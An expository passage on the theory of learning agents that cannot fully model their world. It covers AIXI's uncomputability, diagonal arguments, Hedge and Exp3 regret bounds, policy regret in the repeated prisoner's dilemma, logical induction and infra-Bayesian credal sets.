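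*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for agents that the environment itself runs. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple local rule. Patterns of cells in this grid can carry out any computation, and an agent is a finite region of it. The region's size limits the agent's capacity, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent cannot produce.

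This shows that no memory can have a distinct state for every state of the world, but a complete description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. With a suitable starting row, the automaton can run any computer program. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) used Rule 110 as a prediction task. Agents with deeper networks predicted more accurately, but no finite agent can finish learning, because an infinite part of the row always remains unobserved.

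An agent could easily store the rule, but it would also need the starting row, which may have no short description. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Nobody knows whether our universe has a short complete description, so we can't tell from size alone whether an agent could store one.

The agent's presence in the world doesn't cause an endless regress of models within models either, because a program can contain its own complete source code, even though Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent can't fit inside its own head. In a technique called quining, the program stores a text consisting of its code with a gap where the stored text belongs. It then fills the gap with a quoted copy of the text to get its full code. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) use such a program in one example in *A Formal Solution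 to the Grain of Truth Problem*, and Demski and Garrabrant use quining for an agent that reasons about its own code.

However, an agent can have the code without knowing what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Such an agent has the true hypothesis in memory but lacks the computation to use it in the normal way. Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to the observations, and an agent that can't calculate this probability doesn't know how much weight to give the hypothesis.

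### Running the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so running the agent takes more computation than running any one of them. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, gave this argument in an interview on the podcast AXRP. In her view, a Bayesian agent is certain that the world has low computational complexity because all its hypotheses do.

For example, suppose an agent evaluates every 20-bit program and allows each one a million steps per observation. There are about a million such programs, so the agent needs about 10¹² steps. To include itself among its hypotheses, it would have to allow each program 10¹² steps, but it would then need about 10¹⁸ steps itself. Raising the limit further doesn't help, because the agent always needs about a million times as many steps as it allows each program. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory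 of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent with the same limitation. It is superior to every agent with a program of length l that takes time t per step, but it needs time of the order of t·2ˡ, so it is not one of the agents it is compared with.

A model can sometimes predict an agent without repeating the agent's calculations, although the argument assumes otherwise. An agent might work through a million hypotheses and end up pressing lever 1 forever, and a one-line program would then predict its behaviour perfectly. A learner can also be much simpler than what it learns to predict. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives the example of a predictor that always predicts 0. It eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, however complicated the beginning was.

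A reader of Gelb's post raised the related objection that the difficulty of learning must depend on the hypothesis class as a whole and not on the complexity of its individual members. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points and links, and the learner has two hypotheses. Under the first, the number is the size of the largest clique, a group of points all linked to each other. Under the second, it is the size of the largest independent set, a group of points with no links between them. No known method computes either number quickly for every large network, but a learner that can choose which network to ask about needs only one question. In a network of 50 points with every possible link, the largest clique has 50 points and the largest independent set has one, so the learner can identify the true rule from the answer without any hard calculation.

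The example works, but the learner still can't predict the number for an arbitrary large network, even though it knows the true rule. Knowing the rule therefore hardly helps an agent that has to act on such predictions.

Kosoy replied that the objection was correct but mostly immaterial, because outside contrived examples a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. She finds it extremely implausible that a class could be specified in practice, be feasible to learn and include an exact description of the universe. It is easier to get any two of these properties. A class that contains only the true universe leaves nothing to learn, but whoever specified it would already have to know everything. The class of all computer programs is easy to specify and may include the universe, but learning with it is infeasible. A class of bandits is easy to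 specify and learn, but it doesn't include an exact description of the universe.

Kosoy expects no way around this because people build learning algorithms to supply knowledge that they mostly lack themselves, or that would take too much work to write in by hand. The class therefore has to be very broad and mostly uninformative. This is a plausibility judgement, not a theorem, though it seems right for any agent that someone is likely to build. The problem also has little to do with self-reference, since Alexei would have it too if his game were as complicated as the universe.

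### Defying the prediction

The diagonal argument applies however much an agent can store or compute. Suppose an agent can read a prediction of its next action and always does the opposite. Any definite prediction it reads will then be false. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders can see the map and will build the road to prove it wrong.

Such a world can be simple. As Legg points out, a program for the sequence that always contradicts a given predictor needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to flip its output. Every predictor is therefore always wrong about some sequence hardly more complex than itself, so a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself have a program of roughly n bits or more. A similar result holds for computing time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time.

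*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a counterpart for physical devices that holds whatever the laws of physics are. Suppose a device that answers yes or no is asked whether its answer to this very question will be no. Either answer is wrong. So even in a deterministic universe, no device can correctly answer every question about the universe that contains it. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) adds that this remains true even if the universe has only finitely many possible states, or if the device is more powerful than any computer.

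A second device may be able to answer the question that the first can't, so these results don't make anything unpredictable for everyone. The contradiction also arises only if the agent learns of the prediction and acts against it. If someone always pays their bills, a forecast that they will pay is still correct after they read it.

Randomisation can remove the contradiction even for a contrary agent. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider a program that asks a reflective oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "1", so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If this probability were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "1" every time, and the program would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "0" every time, and the program would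 always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so "equally likely" is a correct prediction, although it doesn't help to guess any particular output.

This solution works because the program gets information about itself only through the oracle's random answers. If it could calculate the oracle's probabilities, it could again do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, so no ordinary computer program can be a reflective oracle.

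### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can simulate, and it always takes the action with the lowest expected loss in their mixture. Irreflexivity applies to AIXI even though it has unlimited memory and time, because AIXI is not computable and an environment that contains it is generally not computable either.

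*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a diagonal argument to prove that AIXI is not computable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Another program could then simulate AIXI and generate an environment μ in which the agent loses 1 at every step as long as it does what AIXI would do, and loses 0 forever after its first deviation. Since μ is computable, it has some positive prior weight, say 0.001. In this environment, AIXI never deviates and loses 1 at every step. Its forecasts of its own losses become accurate, so at some point it expects a future loss above 0.999. But μ has predicted every observation correctly, so its weight is still at least 0.001, and under μ deviating would reduce the loss to 0. The expected loss of deviating is therefore at most 0.999. AIXI should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that its policy was optimal.

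AIXI's class of environments includes some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. AIXI's mixture of these environments is itself in the class, but its choice of action is not. Leike and Hutter trace part of the difficulty to ties. Choosing between two equally good actions is easy, but checking whether they are exactly equally good can take unlimited computation.

None of this would matter for Alexei. AIXI can learn about a computable game without being one of its own hypotheses, because it isn't in the game. Problems arise when its actions become part of what it has to predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which treats its actions and observations as one sequence from one source. In one example, the environment sends the agent's last action back to it. For some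 sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole record of correct responses tends to zero as the record grows, even though the pattern is very simple.

Lattimore and colleagues found the same failure in Solomonoff induction on repeated bits, and the same rescaling of probabilities fixes it here too. The rescaled version learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, so an agent can learn a good deal about its surroundings even if it is outside its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions.

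### Predictors, other learners and self-modification

Suppose a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of Bob. Gelb argues that Bob can't also have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include Omega's model of Bob and so give Bob a perfect model of himself. Two programs can store each other's code, so the difficulty must lie in running the models. If Omega predicts Bob by running Bob's program, and Bob predicts Omega by running Omega's, neither ever finishes. Kosoy therefore regards Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's situation depends on its policy, as a special case of non-realizability. Bob might not need to know how Omega works if he could learn that Omega's predictions come true. But in the standard theory, an environment responds only to actions the agent has actually taken, so it can't directly represent a rule about what Bob would do.

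Two learners that model each other face the same problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that to model other agents accurately, an agent must account for the beliefs they are forming about it. Suppose Ann runs all her hypotheses and one of them is Carl's full program. Running Ann then takes more computation than running Carl. If Carl also runs all his hypotheses and one of them is Ann's full program, running Carl takes more computation than running Ann. These cannot both be true. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that realizability can be inconsistent in games, whereas in ordinary machine learning it is usually only unrealistic. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who both play to win cannot both predict each other better than chance. Random play removes this particular contradiction, but learners still need hypothesis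 classes that contain each other's actual policies.

An agent that considers rewriting itself has to judge how the new version would behave, often in situations that neither version has met. If the new version is more capable, predicting it exactly may take more computation than the present agent has. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that agents built on language models can't even describe themselves fully, because they can use quining to reproduce the code that connects the model to its tools and memory, but not the model's billions of numerical weights. This seems weak as an objection in principle, because a computer stores the weights as a finite file, and an agent could have access to a copy. But even with a copy, the agent couldn't tell how a change to the weights would alter its behaviour without a lot of computation.

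## What can a learner guarantee by competing with the best of its own options?

The shopkeeper with two false weather models would have done better to compare what the two choices actually cost. James Hannan turned this idea into a theorem in the 1950s. The learner starts with a fixed set of options and aims to do almost as well as the best one in hindsight, even if all of them are bad.

Agnostic learning means competing with the best of a set of rules when the data are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Suppose a learner has a finite set of rules for sorting e-mails into spam and non-spam. Whatever the distribution, an agnostic learner picks a rule whose error rate is, with high probability, at most slightly above the lowest in the set. It can do this by picking the rule with the fewest errors on a sample. For 10 rules and a sample of 10,000 e-mails, there is at least a 95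 per cent chance that the chosen rule's error rate is within 3.5 percentage points of the lowest. This guarantee does not require realizability, which would mean that one of the rules makes no errors. If the best rule is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the learner will still probably choose one that is wrong at most 33.5 per cent of the time.

### Hedge

Independent draws are a poor model of a world that reacts to the learner. The Hedge algorithm, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, makes no assumption about where the losses come from. It works as follows for N options and T rounds:

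1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Observe the loss of every option in that round, between 0 and 1, including the options not chosen.
4. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and start the next round.

The proof of its guarantee follows the sum of the weights, W, which starts at N. If the best option has a total loss of L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), so W ends at least that high. But W also shrinks whenever the learner loses. A round in which the learner's expected loss is p multiplies W by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8), by an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's. If L is the learner's total expected loss, it follows that e^(−ηL*) ≤ N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Taking logarithms gives

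L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the best choice of η, √(8 ln N / T), makes the right-hand side equal to √((T/2) ln N).

For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the regret is therefore at most about 107, or 0.011 a round. A million options would raise the bound only to 263. A shopkeeper who used Hedge to choose between sandbags and no sandbags would lose at most 0.056 a day on average over 10,000 days, compared with 0.10 for the Bayesian shopkeeper.

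Bayes' rule is the same weight update with η = 1 and a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis assigned to the observation. When the shopkeeper uses Hedge, the loss is only the cost of floods and sandbags.

Hedge also does well on the two sequences that no coin produces, if it has suitable options. Suppose it can call "heads", "tails", "same as the last flip" or "opposite of the last flip", and the last two options start with heads. On the alternating sequence, "opposite of the last flip" is always right, so Hedge makes at most about 83 mistakes in 10,000 flips on average. On the doubling runs, "same as the last flip" is wrong only when a new run starts, which happens 13 times in 10,000 flips. Hedge then makes at most 96 mistakes on average, while the learner that assumed a biased coin was wrong about a third of the time. If Hedge can call only "heads" or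 "tails", it has no good option on the alternating sequence and is wrong about half the time.

The no-free-lunch argument still applies to Hedge. But if Hedge's options are "always 0" and "always 1", the bound implies that on a sequence built to defeat Hedge, both options are also wrong about half the time.

Hedge's guarantee depends on the random choice in step 2. If an opponent can foresee which of two options the learner will choose, it can give that option a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The learner then loses T in total, while the better option loses at most T/2. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, as long as it doesn't know the outcome of the draw. No algorithm can guarantee much better. Over 10,000 fair coin flips, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average, while the better in hindsight of always guessing heads and always guessing tails makes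 about 40 fewer. Hedge's bound on this difference is 59.

### When the learner sees only its own losses

A learner often sees only the loss of the option it chose. Exp3, a version of Hedge for this situation, uses estimated losses instead. If the learner chooses an option with probability 0.1 and loses 0.5, it records an estimated loss of 0.5/0.1 = 5 for that option and 0 for the others. The estimate is right on average, because the learner chooses that option a tenth of the time and a tenth of 5 is 0.5. The learner then updates the weights as in Hedge.

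The estimates are noisy, so learning takes longer. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a bound of √(7Tk ln k) for Exp3 with k options over T rounds. For 10 options and 10,000 rounds this is about 1,270, or 0.127 a round, which is about twelve times Hedge's bound. Even so, Exp3 avoids the mistake of the impatient agent that lost 0.5 a round forever because it never tried the other lever. If that lever always gives a loss of 0, the bound guarantees Exp3 an average loss below 0.5 in any run of at least 39 rounds.

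### When the world reacts to the learner

Hedge and Exp3 keep their guarantees when the losses depend on the learner's earlier actions, but the guarantees then mean much less. Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss in each round with the loss an alternative action would have had in that round, given the actions the learner actually took before it. Arora and colleagues point out that this describes a strange situation in which the opponent responds to the learner's original actions while the learner secretly plays something else.

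Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows what can go wrong. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs that correspond to a loss of 0.4 each if both players cooperate and 0.8 each if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator has the largest loss. The results after 100 rounds against tit-for-tat are as follows.

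| The player's policy | Total loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 79.2 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Always cooperate | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The constant defector has no ordinary regret because tit-for-tat defected from the second round on, and cooperating against those defections would have been worse. The constant cooperator has a large regret because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have given zero loss. Ordinary regret holds those moves fixed, even though tit-for-tat would not have cooperated 100 times against a defector. Since defecting is better against either move, any learner with low ordinary regret must defect in nearly every round. Hedge and Exp3 therefore learn to defect, and lose about twice as much as a cooperator.

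The last column of the table uses policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had played another action all along and the opponent had responded to that. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ. If the learner's actions are X₁, X₂ and so on, its policy regret is

E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min Σ fₜ(y, …, y),

with the minimum over all constant actions y.

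Policy regret is the more sensible measure, but no learner can keep it low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that looks only at the first move. The learner's first move is some action y with probability p. If it plays y first, its loss is 1 in every later round, and otherwise its loss is 0. Its expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always playing any other action gives zero loss. With two actions, y can be chosen so that p is at least 1/2, which makes the policy regret over 10,000 rounds about 5,000 or more. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round all actions have the same loss. This is the heaven-or-hell problem again, with an opponent in place of the environment. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) uses a similar construction with two partners. One gives a poor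 result if the learner ever plays a certain action, and the other if the learner never plays it.

Low policy regret becomes possible if the opponent's response depends only on the learner's last m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks, play one action throughout each block and give Exp3 only the block's average loss. Against tit-for-tat, whose response depends only on the previous move, ten cooperative moves have an average loss of at most 0.46, even if the loss from cooperating alone is 1, while ten defections have an average loss of at least 0.72. Exp3 can therefore learn to cooperate. For two actions and m = 1, the policy regret is at most about 0.2 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.043 a round over a million. The bound on total policy regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, and later work showed that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. *Minimax-Optimal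 Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies policy regret to opponents that respond to the learner's recent policies, including the current one, and not only to its actions.

Minimising ordinary regret and minimising policy regret can be incompatible, as they are against tit-for-tat. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that the conflict disappears if both players use stable low-regret algorithms, meaning ones whose behaviour hardly changes if the last few moves are changed. Hedge and Exp3 are stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because its next move depends entirely on the last one. Even with stable algorithms, low regret by both measures does not guarantee a good outcome. Two Hedge players in the prisoner's dilemma have low regret by both measures, but they both learn to defect and each loses 0.8 a round.

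A constant action is also a weak competitor in a game where strategies can respond to each other. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the player with strategies that react to the history and may slowly change. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this standard, as one would hope. But the player can achieve low regret only if the competing strategy changes slowly and neither that strategy nor the opponent has perfect memory. Limiting memory to the last m rounds is not enough, because even when m = 1, players can store information in their own moves and carry it forward. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of past moves fades exponentially, and show that low regret is then possible. However, their most general method requires an optimisation step that may be computationally infeasible.

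### Competing with the value of the game

Bounded memory is a strong assumption about other people or programs, and a learner may prefer to lower its standard instead. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied what standard is achievable in a Markov game, a game with states. The players meet for K episodes of H steps. At every step both act, and their actions together determine the losses and the next state. The learner sees the state and its own loss, but not the opponent's action.

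Competing with the best fixed policy in hindsight is infeasible when episodes are long, even with ordinary regret. In the hard case, the learner has to enter a secret code of H binary digits, one per step. The opponent randomises the intermediate states so that they reveal nothing about the code, and the learner finds out only at the end of the episode whether every digit was right. This makes the task a bandit problem with 2ᴴ arms, one for each possible code. Tian and colleagues prove that any algorithm's regret over K episodes must be at least of the order of √(2ᴴK) or K, whichever is smaller. With 20 digits, regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first million. Traps aren't the cause, since every episode starts afresh, and unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

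The difficulty remains even when the learner sees the opponent's actions, according to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022). But the regret can be on the order of √K if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode and either the set of policies the learner is compared with or the set of policies the opponent uses is small enough.

Tian and colleagues instead measure the learner against the minimax value, the lowest expected loss that a player who knew the game could guarantee whatever the opponent did. Their algorithm runs a procedure much like Exp3 in every state and gives more weight to recent episodes. Over K episodes, its regret against the minimax value grows as K^(2/3). The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, so the learner can treat any number of other players as a single opponent, even if they all conspire against it.

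This guarantee protects against the worst case, but it can be quite weak. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always keep the loss to at most 0.8 by defecting, and an opponent who defects can prevent anything better, so the minimax value is 0.8. Once again, someone who always defects against tit-for-tat has no regret.

A stricter standard measures how well the learner could do, state by state, against only the moves that the opponent used in at least one episode. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced this standard as the empirical Nash value. If the opponent never changes its policy, this value is the loss of the best response. The regret of the paper's algorithm grows as √K against a fixed opponent but as K^(2/3) in the worst case.

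The slower rate arises because estimates of future losses lag behind changes in the opponent's behaviour. Suppose the loss in a state is 0 for 990,000 rounds and 1 in each of the next 10,000. The running average stays at or below 0.01, so the learner's estimates for the last 10,000 rounds add up to at most 100, while the actual loss is 10,000. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps such estimates consistent with the losses of whole episodes and achieves √K regret against every opponent. The algorithm is too slow for practical use because it tracks an enormous number of candidate tables of future losses. Bounds for hypotheses that leave the opponent's behaviour undescribed, as in infra-Bayesianism, follow the same pattern.

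### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, so the agent can't be uncertain about what a known program will do. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) judge beliefs about computations by whether anyone could make unlimited profits betting against them.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence such as "this program outputs 0" pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A probability of 0.3 means anyone may buy or sell such shares for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

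The traders in this market are programs that see the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. On day n, a trader may compute only for a time polynomial in n. Each day, its holdings have a possible value under every assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day. If the sentence were proved on day 10, the trader would have risked at most 5 dollars and would gain another 50 cents every day from then on. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices.

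Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion. The program combines all the traders into one firm and limits what each can lose. On day n it finds prices at which the firm's trades would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the rules require trades to vary continuously with prices. The firm's total gain therefore stays below one dollar. If any single trader could profit without limit, the firm would too, so no trader exploits the market. As with Hedge, the guarantee doesn't require any of the competitors to be right about the world.

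We can prove many of the reasoner's properties by imagining a trader who would profit if the property failed. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and there is a proof for each input but no general proof. On day n, the reasoner gives a probability that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. A trader could buy a share in that claim whenever the price is below 99 cents, then wait for the proof before buying again. It would never risk more than a dollar and would earn at least one cent each time. The price can therefore fall below 99 cents only finitely often, so the reasoner comes to expect an output of 0, 1 or 2 long before it could check. If the distant digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the reasoner also learns to give each one a probability of about 10 per cent of being a 7.

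A logical inductor also learns to predict its own probabilities, even for sentences designed to defeat it. For each day n, take a sentence that is true exactly if its own price that day is below 80 cents. Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 80 cents, since the sentence would be true, and sell if it were clearly above, since the sentence would be false. The prices therefore converge to 80 cents, and end up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side they are on. The contrary program built to contradict a reflective oracle had a similar solution, except that the oracle had to answer at random.

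The reasoner's present probabilities also agree in the long run with what it expects its later probabilities to be. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later consider a sentence more than 95 per cent likely, it already considers the sentence at least 95 per cent likely under that supposition. The exact theorem has to allow for paradoxes. Suppose a sentence states that its own later probability will be below 50 per cent. If that probability will be 50 per cent or more, the sentence is false, so the reasoner rightly gives it a probability near zero under that condition. Trusting a successor to act well requires more than this trust in one's own later beliefs.

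None of these theorems provides a useful deadline. Hedge's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 107, but a logical inductor may give absurd probabilities for the first 10,000 days, or the first billion, and still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known convergence bounds are poor and that their algorithm, which finds prices by trying possible ones until some work, wastes computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. A logical inductor also forms beliefs but doesn't make decisions.

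### From beliefs to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions, including those in games, where the other players try to predict what the agent will do. A hypothesis consists of recommended choices and a promised result. A rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that achieve the good results promised. Suppose an agent expects a loss of 0.5 per decision. If the promised loss under one hypothesis is 0.1, but the agent loses 0.6 on average when it follows the recommendations, it may disregard that hypothesis. If the promised loss under another is 0.3, and the agent achieves this in every test, it can't settle for 0.5. The tests can become rarer over time, so that their effect on the agent's average loss becomes negligible.

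The agent judges a hypothesis only by the results of following its advice. It doesn't have to consider how another action would have done against the same moves by the opponent, which is the comparison that made defection look good against tit-for-tat. But a single cooperative move just after a defection still turns out badly against tit-for-tat, so each decision would have to cover a whole match for the test to be fair.

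Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies such agents can converge to when they play each other. Folk theorems typically show that players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a loss of no more than 0.8, so mutual cooperation, with a loss of 0.4 each, is possible, but so are many worse outcomes. These agents also cannot avoid traps, because they must keep testing every hypothesis. If some hypothesis predicts a very good result from an irreversible step, the agent will sooner or later take that step.

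## How can a hypothesis describe only part of the world?

A learner that aims to do about as well as the best of its own options doesn't need a true hypothesis, but it gives up much of what one provides, such as reliable long-range forecasts. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, keeps hypotheses but lets each one describe some features of the world exactly and leave the rest open.

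### An urn with at most 25 red balls

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and we know only that at most 25 are red. A Bayesian has to assign a single probability to the next ball being red. Treating all 26 possible counts as equally likely gives 0.125, but this information supports that prior no better than one with all its weight on 25 red balls. Another option is to say only that the probability is between 0 and 0.25.

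This is Knightian uncertainty, to which the agent assigns no probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. It differs from having probabilities but not trusting them much, because someone with little confidence in a probability of 0.125 will still use it to price every bet on the urn.

The formal counterpart is a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set includes its limits, so it allows red a probability of exactly 0.25. "Convex" means it includes every mixture of its members. The urn allows only the probabilities 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.25, and mixtures fill the gaps. For instance, tossing a fair coin to choose between an urn with 10 red balls and one with 11 gives red a probability of 0.105.

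An agent with a credal set has no single expected loss to minimise, because different members of the set give different expected losses. An infra-Bayesian agent minimises the largest of them. Suppose a draw gives a loss of 1 if the ball is red and 0.1 if it is black. If the probability of red is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.9p. The largest p in the set is 0.25, so the largest expected loss is 0.325. Making the set convex by adding mixtures of its members doesn't change this maximum, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under its components.

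Including mixtures can hide what the agent knows about a single draw. Suppose the urn has either at most 25 red balls or at least 75. With mixtures included, the probability of drawing red can be anything from 0 to 1, as if the agent knew nothing. This makes no difference to a bet on one draw, because all-red and all-black urns were already possible. If the agent draws twice and puts the first ball back, the credal set contains distributions over pairs of draws, and it still reflects what the agent knows. No urn of either kind gives two different colours a probability above 0.375, so no mixture of these urns does either. An urn with 50 red balls would give 0.5, so the set still excludes it.

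Worst-case expected losses don't add up the way ordinary expected losses do. With at most 25 red balls in the urn, a ticket that loses 1 on red has a worst-case expected loss of 0.25. A ticket that loses 1 on black has a worst-case expected loss of 1, since there may be no red balls at all. But someone who holds both tickets loses exactly 1, not 1.25, because no single urn is the worst for both. Ordinary probability is the special case in which the sums always match. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Kosoy said she finds it more elegant to start from these expected values than from the sets, though the two descriptions are equivalent.

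Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) credits Isaac Levi's 1980 work with helping to establish them as a way to represent beliefs, and Peter Walley's 1991 book with providing one of the standard foundations for reasoning with them. This field is called imprecise probability. There is also an established literature on worst-case planning for agents that know the rules of their environment only within limits. Kosoy had heard only vaguely of imprecise probability when she started. She and Appel added the connection to the theory of learning agents and a richer kind of set that an agent can update without undermining its own plans.

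### Forecasts that converge to a set

Kosoy (2017) proved an early result about pure prediction in *Forecasting using incomplete models*. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. For example, it might contain every distribution under which every second bit repeats the bit before it, whatever process generates the other bits. Kosoy showed that, for a countable list of incomplete models, a single forecaster can work for all of them. If the true distribution belongs to any model on the list, the forecasts converge, with probability one, to what that model allows given the observations so far.

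Several incomplete models can be true of the same sequence, and the forecasts then converge to all of them. This convergence is weaker than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which covers all statements about the infinite future at once. With incomplete models, whoever sets up the forecaster decides in advance how much the distant future counts.

The construction is related to logical induction, with gamblers in place of traders. Suppose the forecaster gives red a probability of 0.40 when an incomplete model allows at most 0.25. A gambler can then sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar on red. The expected profit is at least 15 cents under every distribution the model allows, so the gambler needn't know which one is true. Such a bet is guaranteed to exist only if the set of allowed distributions is convex and the forecast lies outside it. Since no gambler's profits can grow without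 limit, the forecaster must eventually stop making mistakes of this kind.

Kosoy describes the setting as partially realizable. The truth must belong to one of the sets, but an adversary may choose it from within that set, even in reaction to the forecasts. The sets can also restrict what the learner sees, and not just when a pattern applies. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings and returns a random one 30 per cent of the time. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is pointed at, and a single incomplete model captures this.

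Daniel Filan, the interviewer for AXRP, asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over the set. An average of distributions is a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about everything the set left open. Suppose the set contains all the distributions under which every even-numbered bit is 0. If the average treats the odd-numbered bits as flips of a fair coin, a Bayesian who adopts it is certain that half of them will be 1 in the long run. That certainty comes from the averaging, not from the original hypothesis, and a different weighting would make the Bayesian certain of something else. No average that the learner can compute avoids the problem, since the odd-numbered bits may follow no computable rule.

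### Laws

An agent that acts needs hypotheses about what its policies lead to. A law Λ, which older texts call a belief function, assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories. The simplest way to build a law is to take a set of environments, let the policy interact with each, and collect the resulting distributions together with their mixtures and limits. An ordinary environment is a law with just one distribution for each policy.

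For the bird with three levers, one law is that lever 1 yields seeds with a probability of at least 0.8, whatever happened before. It puts no restriction on the other two levers. The worst-case expected loss of a policy under a law is

L(π, Λ, γ) = max E_P[L],

where the maximum runs over the distributions P in Λ(π) and L is the discounted total loss. Always pressing lever 1 has a worst-case expected loss of 0.2, and always pressing lever 2 has one of 1.

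Policies in this theory are deterministic. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, treats a coin toss as an action whose result the agent then observes. A law can therefore describe a biased coin, or one that somebody else can read, whereas a theory with randomised policies implicitly assumes that the agent has a perfect, private source of randomness.

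They also argue that laws are preferable to plain sets of environments, because different sets can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the agent takes one action, 0 or 1, and sees one bit. In one environment the bit equals the action, and in another it is the opposite, so either action can lead to either bit. Adding a third environment, in which the bit is always 0, doesn't change the possible outcomes of any policy, so the sets with and without it give the same law.

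Laws can be combined much like statements in logic. If two laws are both true of the world, so is the law containing only the distributions they share. For example, "at most 25 red balls" and "at least 10" together put the probability of drawing a red ball between 0.10 and 0.25. If two laws share no distributions, they contradict each other.

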